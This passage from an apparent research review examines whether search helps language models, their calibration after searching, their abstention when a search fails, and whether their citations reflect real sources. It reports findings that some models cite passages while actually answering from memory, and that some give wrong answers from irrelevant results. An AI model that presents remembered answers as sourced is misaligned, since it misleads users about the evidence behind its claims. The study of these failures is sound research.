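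A search can return excellent pages that add nothing to what a model knows, as a search for the capital of France would. Predicting the quality of a search is therefore not enough to predict whether it will help. Tian and colleagues tried to predict both how good an answer written with the retrieved documents would be and how much better it would be than one written without them. They used an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, with three ways of retrieving from Wikipedia. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of the questions matches the true order exactly and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

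Before the model answered, the best combinations of signals had a correlation of 0.29 to 0.33 with answer quality, depending on the retriever, but only 0.22 to 0.24 with gain. These signals included the documents' predicted relevance, how surprising their text was to the model, and how readable they were. Adding the model's confidence in its finished answer raised the correlation with quality to between 0.37 and 0.40, but the correlation with gain to only about 0.25, since a model that is confident after reading a page may already have been right without it.

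*Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found the same pattern in agents that search several times. For the agent Search-R1, the best correlation with answer quality at each step was 0.44, and the best correlation with improvement since the previous step was 0.32.

### Predicting the gain from retrieval

The most thorough comparison of predictors is by Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*. They define the gain from retrieval as

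log [(Q₁ + ε) / (Q₀ + ε)],

where Q₁ is the quality of the answer with retrieved passages, Q₀ is the quality without them, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If quality doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is log 2, or about 0.69. It is also 0.69 if quality doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, although the difference in quality is then only a quarter as large. The gain is positive whenever retrieval improves the answer, so it can guide a yes-or-no choice. It can't be weighed directly against the cost of a search, because it measures a ratio.

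The researchers tested Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered every question from memory and again with five Wikipedia passages, retrieved either by BM25 or by a method that compares meanings. Three small language models scored the answers against reference answers. Retrieval raised scores on average, but on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one page, it lowered them for over 30% of questions. Many of those drops were probably trivial, because most score changes were close to zero and the scores are continuous, so a slight change of wording can lower them.

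The table shows how well each predictor correlated with the actual gain for Falcon with BM25. Quality here is the probability that the reference answer implies the model's answer. This measure agreed better with GPT-4o's judgements than the other two.

| Predictor | What it needs | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the question's words | Question, collection statistics | 0.120 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
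| Agreement with a stronger ranker | Search results | 0.253 | 0.213 | 0.190 |
| Trained text classifier | Question, passages | 0.428 | 0.405 | 0.403 |
| Internal Prober | Activations on the question, with and without passages | 0.484 | 0.476 | 0.517 |
| Fall in the model's uncertainty | Both answers | 0.330 | 0.280 | 0.388 |
| Trained text classifier | Question, passages, answer from memory | 0.485 | 0.546 | 0.609 |
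| Trained text classifier | Question, passages, both answers | 0.503 | 0.599 | 0.653 |

Dado and colleagues call the predictors used before retrieval "entirely ineffective". Their correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.14 across both models, both retrieval methods, all the question sets and all the quality measures. Untrained predictors that used the retrieved results did somewhat better, and training a classifier on 24,000 questions helped a lot. The best predictor, which read both finished answers, reached a correlation of 0.89 on TriviaQA with another quality measure. By then the system has done all the work and only has to choose between the two answers.

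The Internal Prober estimates how good each answer would be before the language model writes it. It runs the model once on the question alone and once on the question with the passages, then compares estimates made from the activations. With this method, the model wrote 82 to 95% fewer tokens. In the table, a classifier that read the answer the model wrote from memory did as well as the Internal Prober on Natural Questions and better on the other two sets, although Dado and colleagues describe the Internal Prober as often better than predictors that read only one of the two answers. When the model wrote the first few tokens of each answer, the Internal Prober came close to the best predictor, but it improved little after about eight tokens. Answers to trivia questions are often short, so eight tokens may contain most of the answer.

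The Internal Prober is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than an ordinary probe would be, because it includes small trained additions to the language model that change the model's activations to make them better at predicting gain. The result shows that a model can learn the task from many examples, but not that it could do the task before this training.

Every predictor that worked needed the retrieved passages, which is a bigger limitation. These predictors can help a system decide whether to use the results of a search it has already run, but an agent has to decide whether to search in the first place. The three predictors that could have helped with that decision were simple formulas based on word statistics, and none used information about what the model knew, so their failure doesn't prove that a search's success can't be predicted beforehand. Wu and colleagues' utility estimators are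 a fairer test because they were trained for the purpose and used the model's activations, but they too were often close to chance.

#### Using the predictions

Dado and colleagues then gave the model's answer with passages when the predicted gain was positive, and its answer from memory otherwise. GPT-4o graded Falcon's answers on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Policy | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
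|---|---|---|---|
| Never use passages | 0.380 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| Always use passages | 0.477 | 0.525 | 0.764 |
| Internal Prober chooses | 0.501 | 0.530 | 0.782 |
| Better of the two answers, in hindsight | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.821 |

The predictions recovered about 30% of the possible improvement on Natural Questions and TriviaQA but only 8% on HotpotQA, even though HotpotQA had many negative gains. They were also less useful with the better retriever, because it returns fewer misleading passages and so leaves fewer mistakes to avoid. In five of 18 comparisons that used this retriever, the Internal Prober's choices were no better than always using the passages.

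### Models that imitate a search engine

A model that could imagine the results of a search might judge from them whether the search was worthwhile. Two training methods from 2025 seem to suggest that models can imagine search results. In *ZeroSearch*, a language model stands in for the search engine and writes pages in response to queries, so that another model can practise searching without paying for real searches. In *SSRL* (self-search reinforcement learning), a model writes its own queries and then writes the results from memory.

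Both methods show that a model can write pages realistic enough for training, but not that it can predict what an actual search would return. In *ZeroSearch*, the prompt for the model that stands in for the search engine includes the question, the correct answer, and an instruction to write either useful or useless pages. The model therefore never has to predict whether a real index contains the answer, as a search agent needs to do.

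The pages a model writes in *SSRL* can't contain facts that are missing from its weights. Writing them may help it recall a fact it would otherwise miss, much as reasoning does, and that would raise p0. But a model could write a convincing page about the Accord of Velmorath, the invented treaty in *When2Tool*, as easily as one about a real treaty. To show that a model can usefully predict what an index contains, researchers would need to compare its imitated results with real ones, question by question, and check whether the imitated results lacked an answer when the real ones did.

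### Asking for a forecast

The closest thing to a direct test is SearchHorizonBench, the benchmark by Ning and colleagues that supplied the earlier figures on the tradeoffs of searching. A model first receives the question, the name of the model that will answer it and a description of the tools. It then forecasts the probability that the answer will be correct without a search, and the probability that it will be correct if the answering model may search up to three times. The researchers ran each option four times per question to measure the actual outcomes.

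The repetitions reduce the effect of luck, which can be large when comparing a single run with search to a single run without it. If a search raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 90% and the runs are independent, the search will appear to make no difference in 58% of such comparisons and to do harm in 6%. Ning and colleagues used the repetitions to remove this noise from their measure of error.

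The main test used 1,632 questions that require combining two or more facts. Allowing search raised the success rate by 5.7 points on average. In this table, the Brier score covers both forecasts, and the last column gives the average squared error in the forecast gain, which is the difference between the two forecasts.

| Source of the forecast | Brier score | Squared error in the gain |
|---|---|---|
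| The model | 0.237 | 0.077 |
| Average success rates on 120 earlier questions | 0.215 | 0.046 |
| Average success rates for each type of question | 0.184 | 0.045 |
| The model, corrected using the 120 questions | 0.180 | 0.046 |

The model's forecasts were worse than always predicting the average success rates. Correcting them with results from earlier questions greatly improved their Brier score, but almost none of that improvement came from predicting how much searching would help. The corrected forecasts mostly identified which questions were hard with or without search.

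A forecaster can do well on the Brier score in this way and still be useless for deciding when to search. Suppose the true chances of answering a question correctly are 60% without a search and 90% with one. Forecasting 75% for both adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier score, while forecasting 30% and 60% adds 0.09. The first forecast scores better, but it implies that searching has no benefit, while the second correctly implies a benefit of 30 percentage points.

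More training data didn't solve the problem. Ning and colleagues trained several simple predictors on up to 1,100 questions, using the same answering model and search engine as in the test. The best predictor explained 0.7% of the variation in gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the gains varied widely between questions.

These results may understate what models can do. The researchers turned off reasoning for the forecasts, so the model couldn't consider where an answer might be published or what it would type into the search engine. They also kept only questions whose answers had support in Wikipedia. This excluded questions for which a model might easily foresee a failed search, such as what Shakespeare ate on his tenth birthday. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether models can tell which facts are in an index.

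It also covers the final answer, so a forecast can be wrong because the model misjudged the search, its memory or its reading. There seems to be no published test in which a model forecasts only f, the chance that the search will find the answer, and the forecast is scored against the pages that come back. Such a test would be simple to build from questions with known answers, as long as many of those answers were missing from the index.

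On these questions, a better forecast would mainly have saved tokens. Ning and colleagues estimated its value by giving a decision rule the results of two trial runs of each option, without counting the tokens those runs used. When the score deducted 0.005 of a correct answer per thousand tokens, the rule scored 2.5 points higher than the better of always searching and never searching. With no deduction, it did no better than always searching.

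Another rule, based on need alone, had the model answer twice from memory and search only if the answers disagreed. This lowered the success rate by 1.9 points compared with always searching. It used fewer tokens, even counting the two trial answers, but the reduction was too small to make up for the lost accuracy.

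## Does access to search make models overconfident?

After a search agent has read its results, the estimate that matters is the chance that its answer is right. Benchmarks usually measure this by asking the model to state a percentage along with its answer. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, argue that web search pushes this percentage too high, while running code lowers it. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, reaches the same conclusion about search in commercial models, though both results are less clear than they first appear.

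### Higher confidence in wrong answers

Xuan and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, under three conditions. In the first, it answered from memory. In the second, it had a tool and instructions for using it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. In the third, it had also been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for reaching right answers with the tool.

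They then averaged the model's stated confidence over the questions it got wrong in all three conditions, so that each average covers the same questions.

| Questions | Accuracy (memory → tool → tool and training) | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 15.5% → 34.3% → 43.1% | 0.879 → 0.901 → 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7% → 22.4% → 27.4% | 0.859 → 0.911 → 0.967 |
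| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2% → 4.4% → 18.2% | 0.968 → 0.915 → 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7% → 5.8% → 19.8% | 0.968 → 0.904 → 0.879 |
| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4% → 48.6% → 77.0% | 0.971 → 0.913 → 0.890 |

Some of the rise in confidence in wrong answers with search is rational, because search makes answers more likely to be right. If a perfectly calibrated model couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it would state its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. On Natural Questions, that would be 15.5% for answers from memory and 43.1% for answers from the trained search agent. Its confidence in wrong answers would rise by almost 28 points while it stayed perfectly calibrated, compared with Qwen's rise of 7 points.

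Qwen's overall calibration on Natural Questions probably improved. If it was about as confident in its other answers from memory as in these wrong ones, its ECE (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was around 0.72, from a confidence of 0.879 and an accuracy of 0.155. The trained search agent's ECE was 0.528. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives 0.67 from memory, compared with 0.699 for the trained agent, so calibration there changed little.

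The result is still worrying because searching didn't help on these questions. A model that treated its search results as evidence should sometimes have noticed that they didn't settle the question and become less confident. Training may be part of the problem. On Natural Questions, access to the search tool raised confidence by 0.022, and training added another 0.047. The training rewarded right answers and gave the model no reason to express doubt about wrong ones.

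The contrast with code is harder to interpret because the task changed along with the tool. When Qwen had Python but no training, its accuracy on the AIME competition problems fell by more than half, so lower confidence was partly justified. The trained model is more interesting because it was more accurate than the model without tools but less confident in its errors, though its confidence in wrong answers was still 87 to 89%. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats having searched as if it had checked its answer. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

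A later experiment in the same paper complicates the explanation that noisy search results cause overconfidence. The researchers switched the trained search agent from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to a live web search service, which they regard as noisier. On difficult factual questions, its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 76.2% and its ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.213. The agent was very confident both before and after the switch, but it was right more often with the better search results.

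A model that is overconfident at every level of confidence can't have an ECE above its error rate (1 minus its accuracy). The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is largest when it states 100% every time, and that gap equals its error rate. For the agent with web search, the limit is 0.238.

### Four commercial models

Kale tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with OpenAI's and Anthropic's built-in search tools. The models could search up to twice per question but did not have to.

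The first set has 783 questions about older facts that the models could have learned in training, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996. Each model answered them with and without search and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. The second set has 288 questions about the present, such as who currently runs an organisation. All the answers had changed since the models' training data ended, so the models answered these only with search. For comparison, Kale also ran them with an external pipeline built on Google Search.

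| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, search | Recent facts, built-in search | Recent facts, Google pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

The models searched on 87.5 to 93.9% of the questions about recent facts, so they usually searched when they needed to. Failing to search explains only a minority of the errors. Two annotators identified the first step that went wrong in each of a sample of wrong answers that followed a search. Most of these failures came from poor queries or poor sources, and fewer came from misreading a good source.

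When asked who was chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, the model searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and named a different chief executive. When asked who was president of Mozambique in 1996, it relied on a newspaper article from 1975. A model asked where the latest Summer Olympics had been held misread a list of host cities that included Paris in 2024 and answered Tokyo. The Google pipeline's much higher scores suggest that these models can usually answer such questions when they get suitable results.

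#### Calibration figures that don't add up

Kale reports that search made calibration worse in all four models and concludes that search inflates their confidence. The reported expected calibration errors (ECEs) don't support this conclusion. GPT-5 was right on 90.7% of the older facts with search. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.093, but the reported ECE is 0.17. The other three models' ECEs with search are also higher than overconfidence alone could have produced.

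An ECE can exceed the limit if a model is underconfident in some of its answers. If GPT-5's ECE of 0.17 is accurate, at least 0.077 of it, or nearly half, comes from underconfidence.

Kale may have measured calibration only on the questions where a model searched. Models tend to search on harder questions, so accuracy would be lower on those questions and the limit on ECE would be higher. This would make three of the four ECEs possible, but not GPT-5-mini's, and it wouldn't explain any of the Brier scores.

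Other figures conflict too. The tables showing how answers changed when search became available don't match the overall accuracies reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Annotators reportedly examined 150 wrong answers per model on the older facts, but at the reported accuracies GPT-5 gave only about 73 wrong answers with search, Sonnet about 103 and GPT-5-mini about 121. In the abstract, every model scores below 70% on recent facts, but in the results GPT-5 scores 71.4%. These discrepancies are all in the version revised in August 2026.

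The calibration figures can't show that search made these models overconfident, and someone would need to recalculate them from the individual answers to test this. Search probably did greatly improve the two smaller models, since they gained more than 30 points each, and models probably do usually search when a question is about the present. The examples of failed searches are informative whatever the exact proportions.

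Confidence stated before a search still looks useful. Kale simulated a system that searched only when a model's confidence without search fell below a threshold. The system did better than searching on the same number of randomly chosen questions, and its accuracy peaked before it was searching on every question. The number of searches also indicated how likely an answer was to be right. On older facts, GPT-5-mini was right 94.3% of the time when it didn't search, 85.7% after one search and 65.2% after two. Models are likely to search again when a question is hard, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean the second search did harm.

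### Confidence changes less than accuracy

The idea that browsing harms calibration goes back at least to *BrowseComp* (April 2025), which tested models on 1,266 very difficult web research questions and reported higher calibration errors when they could browse. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) described the same trend on 289 Chinese questions. The model DeepSeek-R1 had a calibration error of 59% without search, compared with 65% for DeepSeek's search product.

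With search, however, accuracy also fell, from 23.2% to 7.6%. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By that calculation, confidence fell from about 82% to 73%, a smaller drop than the 15.6-point fall in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model had replaced better answers from memory with information from unreliable pages.

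The other results don't show a consistent effect of search. DeepSeek's standard search product had a calibration error of 66%, compared with 72% for the company's V3 model without search. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches many times, had the highest accuracy of all the systems tested (42.9%) and by far the lowest calibration error (9%). These results compare whole products, which may differ in much more than access to search.

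In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a controlled comparison of the same models with worse and better search. They collected about 100,000 documents for 830 of the BrowseComp questions, then ran each model with BM25 and again with a much stronger retriever that matches meanings. In this table, the first figure is with BM25 and the second with the stronger retriever.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
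|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 69.0% → 54.7% |
| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 12.6% → 16.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 13.5% → 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% → 36.8% | 29.8% → 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 22.0% → 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% → 28.7% | 51.6% → 44.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% → 10.4% | 57.4% → 59.8% |

Better retrieval lowered the calibration error of seven of the nine models tested. Adding calibration error to accuracy again gives a rough estimate of confidence. GPT-4.1's confidence rose only from about 84% to 90%, although its accuracy rose by 21 points. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence rose from about 44% to 61%, much closer to its 22-point gain in accuracy. So some models adjust their confidence to the quality of their results far more than others do, but confidence generally changes less than accuracy.

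Worse retrieval has the reverse effect. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) reports tests that kept the same questions but used supporting documents translated into other languages. With the strong retriever, accuracy fell by roughly 16 to 23 points and calibration error rose. The agents generally searched more, but this didn't make up for the lost accuracy.

Searching more doesn't seem to inflate confidence by itself. When Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B, OpenAI's smaller open model, from low to high, its searches per question rose from about 2 to 24 with the stronger retriever. Its accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%, and its calibration error fell from 36.3% to 27.8%. The extra reasoning may have caused the improvement, but if every search had added false confidence, the model's calibration should have become much worse.

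The effect also depends on the subject. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tests forecasting, found that search helped consistently in economics and sport, but often had no effect or made forecasts worse in politics and in science and technology. The paper contrasts this with Lacombe and colleagues (2025), who reported that search improved calibration on general questions.

#### Newer models on harder questions

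The best models now score above 90% on BrowseComp, so researchers have built harder tests. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions generated from links between Wikipedia pages, with obscure subjects and clues that fit many possible answers. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) has 300 questions that require Korean sources, written and checked by native speakers. Three models took both tests.

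| Model | LoHoSearch: accuracy | LoHoSearch: calibration error | K-BrowseComp: accuracy | K-BrowseComp: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.7% | 48% | 45.7% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.0% | 35% | 30.0% | 18% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12.8% | 58% | 30.7% | 27% |

All three models had larger calibration errors on the test where they were less accurate. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate on both tests, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro had smaller calibration errors, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

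Neither test included a condition without search, so we can't tell from these figures whether search caused the overconfidence. The choice of questions probably contributed. Zhao and colleagues removed questions that a DeepSeek search agent answered correctly in several attempts. A model that was well calibrated on ordinary questions could look overconfident on questions chosen partly because another model had failed on them.

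Grading may also add to the apparent overconfidence. The BrowseComp grading prompt, which Zhou and colleagues reproduce, records a confidence of 100% when a model doesn't give one. Zhao and colleagues used this prompt for part of their grading and note that some models left out their confidence.

Even badly inflated confidence can help identify the better answers. *BrowseConf* (2025) reports that when models stated a confidence of 90 to 94% on BrowseComp, even the better model was right only 53% of the time. But accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70%, and more than double the overall average when confidence was above 95%. On LoHoSearch, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 9.3% of the time when it answered once, and 24.6% of the time when the most confident of its 16 answers was chosen. At least one of the 16 was right for 38.3% of the questions, so choosing by confidence achieved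 just over half of the possible improvement.

### Answering from incomplete evidence

A search often returns pages about the right subject that don't contain the answer. To distinguish this from successful retrieval, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

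This definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can apply it while it is running. On 115 examples labelled by people, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the text was sufficient 93% of the time. Joren and colleagues used Gemini to label the retrieved text for three sets of questions, then sorted the tested models' responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

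Adding retrieved text made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Retrieval is meant to let a model answer questions it otherwise couldn't, so the drop is not a fault in itself. Without retrieved text, Gemini had abstained on every question, so answering even one would have lowered its rate.

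When the text was insufficient to answer the question, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially if the question required several steps. Models varied a good deal, and Claude abstained the most. In Xie and colleagues' newer tests, described earlier, search reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by only a few points in most models, so the large drops reported in 2024 may not apply to current systems.

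Having models abstain whenever the text is insufficient would be a poor solution, because the leading models still answered correctly in 35 to 62% of those cases. Sometimes a model answered from memory or guessed correctly between two options. In other cases, the text supplied part of the answer and the model's memory supplied the rest. For example, one question asked which role an actress from a particular film had played in a television series. The text listed the film's actresses, but the role had to come from the model's memory.

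Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from two inputs, the system's confidence in its answer and a label for whether the text was sufficient to answer the question. The system abstained when the predicted risk was too high. For most models and question sets, this gave higher accuracy on the questions answered than using confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10 percentage points for Google's Gemma 27B on part of HotpotQA, but the label didn't improve accuracy for the same model on another set of multi-step questions.

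The label improved the predictions, which it couldn't have done if the models' confidence had already fully accounted for whether their sources contained the answer. This is good evidence that the models didn't lower their confidence enough when their sources lacked the answer. A second model could help correct this, because it can check the sources without access to the first model's confidence.

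### Confidence in memory after a search

People seem to make a related mistake about their own knowledge. In 2015 the psychologists Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported that people who had searched the internet for explanations gave higher estimates of how well they could explain unrelated things without it. The equivalent error in a model would be an inflated p0, its estimated chance of being right without a search, rather than too much confidence in an answer it had just found. Xuan and colleagues and Kale asked models only about the answer they had just given, so their results don't show whether models make this error. A direct test would be to have a model search for one topic, ask it how likely it is to answer an unrelated question correctly from memory, and compare that estimate with the one it gives in a new conversation. A result from Kadavath and colleagues weakly suggests that models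 may not share the human bias, since a hint from a different maths problem lowered their model's estimate of its chance of success. If an agent did share the bias, each search would make it more likely to skip the next one, even when it needed to look something up.

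## What do models do and say when a search finds nothing?

A search tool normally returns its best matches whether or not any of them contains the answer, so a model can read five irrelevant passages without any sign that the search has failed. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) changed the tool so that it could report a failure, and tested how models responded.

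### A tool that reports failure

The researchers used 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, with a BM25 index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They ran each question with the complete index, and again after filtering out every passage that mentioned the answer or came from the articles that supplied it. In the second run, a right answer could come only from the model's memory.

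The study tested seven models. Search-R1 kept its own prompt, and the other six were instructed to use the search tool and finish with a short answer, or "unknown" if they couldn't answer. When the answer was missing, the tool returned either its usual passages or a failure message, which the models had no reason to expect. The main failure message stated that the search had found nothing reliable and that the index might not contain the information.

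This table averages the two sets of questions for runs where the answer was missing from the index. The first figure is for runs with the usual passages, and the second is for runs with the failure message. The rows don't add up to 100% because some runs ended without an answer, including about a quarter of Sonnet 5.5's.

| Model | Abstained | Wrong | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% → 94% | 82% → 5% | 4% → 1% |
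| Qwen3-32B | 31% → 100% | 62% → 0% | 5% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% → 57% | 50% → 26% | 12% → 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% → 3% | 41% → 40% | 32% → 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% → 4% | 51% → 47% | 41% → 45% |
| Search-R1 | 0% → 1% | 96% → 94% | 4% → 5% |

For the two Qwen models and Haiku, the message raised average abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, it raised abstention only from 1.4% to 3.2%. The older Sonnet 4.6 also responded weakly, with abstention rising from 9% to 21% on HotpotQA and from 5% to 7% on Natural Questions.

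With the message, Qwen3-8B went from 1.4 searches per question to 4.1 on HotpotQA. The message apparently led it to try again before giving up. This result is an exception to Chandradevan and colleagues' conclusion that the message didn't increase searches by the models that followed it.

The researchers also compared five wordings of the message with an instruction in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions. That instruction told the models to answer "unknown" if the results contained no supporting evidence. These are the average abstention rates:

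| What the model received | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual passages | 24.4% | 1.4% |
| Usual passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% | 1.8% |
| An empty list | 79.4% | not run on Opus |
| The code "NULL_RESULT" | 79.5% | 2.8% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% | 3.2% |
| The code, an explanation and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% | 5.9% |
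| Usual passages, with the system-prompt instruction | 32.3% | 17.3% |

The warning did little, probably because the models could still draw on the irrelevant passages. With the usual tool, 65% of wrong answers copied words from a passage that didn't answer the question. Removing the passages produced most of the change in the Qwen models, but Haiku also needed the advice, which raised its abstention rate from 57% to 81%.

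Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded more to the system prompt than to the tool. This may be a side effect of training models to give tool output less authority than developers' instructions, a sensible precaution because web pages can contain planted commands. But even with the system-prompt instruction, the two models abstained on only about one question in six.

### Can the tool detect its own failure?

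The software that produced the messages in those tests had information that the answer was missing. A real search tool doesn't, so it has to guess. This is easy when nothing matches the query. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about concepts that don't exist, observes that web search often helps commercial chatbots abstain, probably because it returns no matches. Rare but real terms are harder, since a search may return a few weak matches and the model may make up the rest.

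Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors. The simplest used query performance prediction, with a formula based on 14 statistics of the BM25 scores. Another used a reranker, which reads the query and a passage together and scores how well they match. The researchers set these detectors' thresholds so that at most 5% of answerable practice questions would trigger a false alarm, and also tried the reranker at 10%. The last detector used Qwen3-8B to judge whether each passage could support an answer, removed the passages that failed, and sent the failure message if none were left.

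Here are the results when Qwen3-8B was also the model answering the questions. The first figure in each cell is for Natural Questions and the second for HotpotQA.

| Detector | Missing answers detected | False alarms on answerable questions | Abstention when the answer was missing | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 12% | 31.5% / 28.0% |
| BM25 scores | 16% / 37% | 5% / 7% | 26% / 26% | 31.1% / 28.3% |
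| Reranker, 5% limit | 26% / 39% | 4% / 6% | 29% / 32% | 31.5% / 30.0% |
| Reranker, 10% limit | 46% / 61% | 8% / 11% | 45% / 45% | 30.7% / 29.7% |
| Language model judge | 61% / 71% | 28% / 34% | 54% / 57% | 30.4% / 27.0% |
| Perfect detector | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 91% / 97% | 31.5% / 28.0% |

The detectors with few false alarms missed most failures. The judge caught more, but it also sent the message on about a third of the questions the index could answer.

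Chandradevan and colleagues warn that a model that follows the judge will miss the answer whenever the judge raises a false alarm. For Qwen3-8B, though, all the false alarms together lowered accuracy by only about a point. Most of them probably came on questions where the model would have failed anyway, since it answered fewer than a third of the answerable ones. A question counted as answerable if the index held the answer, even when the model's query didn't retrieve it.

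The judge lowered accuracy more for better models that followed its judgments. On answerable HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 32% to 24%, and Haiku's fell from 54% to 45%. Opus 5.5's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 54.1% to 58.4%, even though the judge raised false alarms on 16% of the questions. The judge had removed irrelevant passages, and Opus could still answer from memory when nothing was left.

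Whether a detector is worth having depends on how often the index lacks the answer. On HotpotQA, the BM25 detector reduced Qwen3-32B's wrong answers by 14 per hundred questions with missing answers, and its right answers by 1. It also cost 3.7 right answers per hundred answerable questions. If avoiding a wrong answer is worth as much as giving a right one, the detector pays when

13x > 3.7(1 − x),

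where x is the share of questions whose answer is missing. That means x must be above about 22%. The true threshold may be lower, because false alarms also prevent some wrong answers on answerable questions.

A better detector would help some models more than others. The judge sent Haiku at least one failure message on 75% of the Natural Questions with missing answers, but its abstention rate rose only from 16% to 24%. Haiku searched about four times per question, so it may have received passages from its other searches and answered from those.

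### Answering from memory without disclosing it

After a failed search, a model's reply can mislead the user about the answer or about where it came from. Suppose a user asks who Laertes' father is in *Hamlet*, and the search returns nothing. If the model replies "Claudius", the answer is wrong. If it replies "Polonius", the answer is right, but the user may assume that it came from the search. If it replies "I found a page that names Polonius", the name is right, but the model has falsely reported what the search found.

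When shown the failure message, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory and 43% incorrectly. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, they would have scored slightly better by always abstaining. But the scoring required exact names and rejected some right answers, so answering may have been better than abstaining.

Answering wasn't dishonest in itself, because the failure message didn't forbid answers from memory and a model that knows the answer would mislead the user by replying "unknown". The most useful reply would probably be that the search found nothing but the model remembers the answer as Polonius. The user would then know that no source supported the answer, which matters because only about 47% of the answers these two models gave were right.

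The results show that Sonnet and Opus often answer from memory after a search fails, but Chandradevan and colleagues didn't measure whether the models disclose this. The researchers scored only the short final answer, which had to be a few words or "unknown", so mentioning the failed search earlier in the reply would not have changed the score.

Telling a model not to answer without evidence can remove more right answers than wrong ones. Across the two sets of questions, the system-prompt instruction raised Opus's abstention rate by about 20 percentage points. Its right answers fell by 16 points and its wrong ones by 4, possibly because the irrelevant passages seemed to support many of the wrong answers, while the right answers came from memory and had no support. Sonnet lost more wrong answers than right ones, so the effect isn't general. The researchers tested the instruction together with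 the failure message only on the Qwen models, which already abstained almost every time.

Tokenfeed's *AI search agents are mostly agreeing with themselves*, a short news summary, describes a related test of eleven frontier models on BrowseComp. When researchers removed the supporting documents from the index, every model did worse than it had without search. If this result holds, an agent whose search has failed may do better to ignore the results and answer from memory, as long as it tells the user it is doing so.

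#### Citations that hide the source

A citation normally shows where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models' citations do this. They changed a fact, usually a date, in all the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If a model gave the changed fact, it had used the passages, and if it still gave the original, it had used its memory.

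Among the answers that could be classified, the share from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest one tested, which has 14 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, at 15.7%. In the four larger models, 89 to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, although none of the passages still contained the date.

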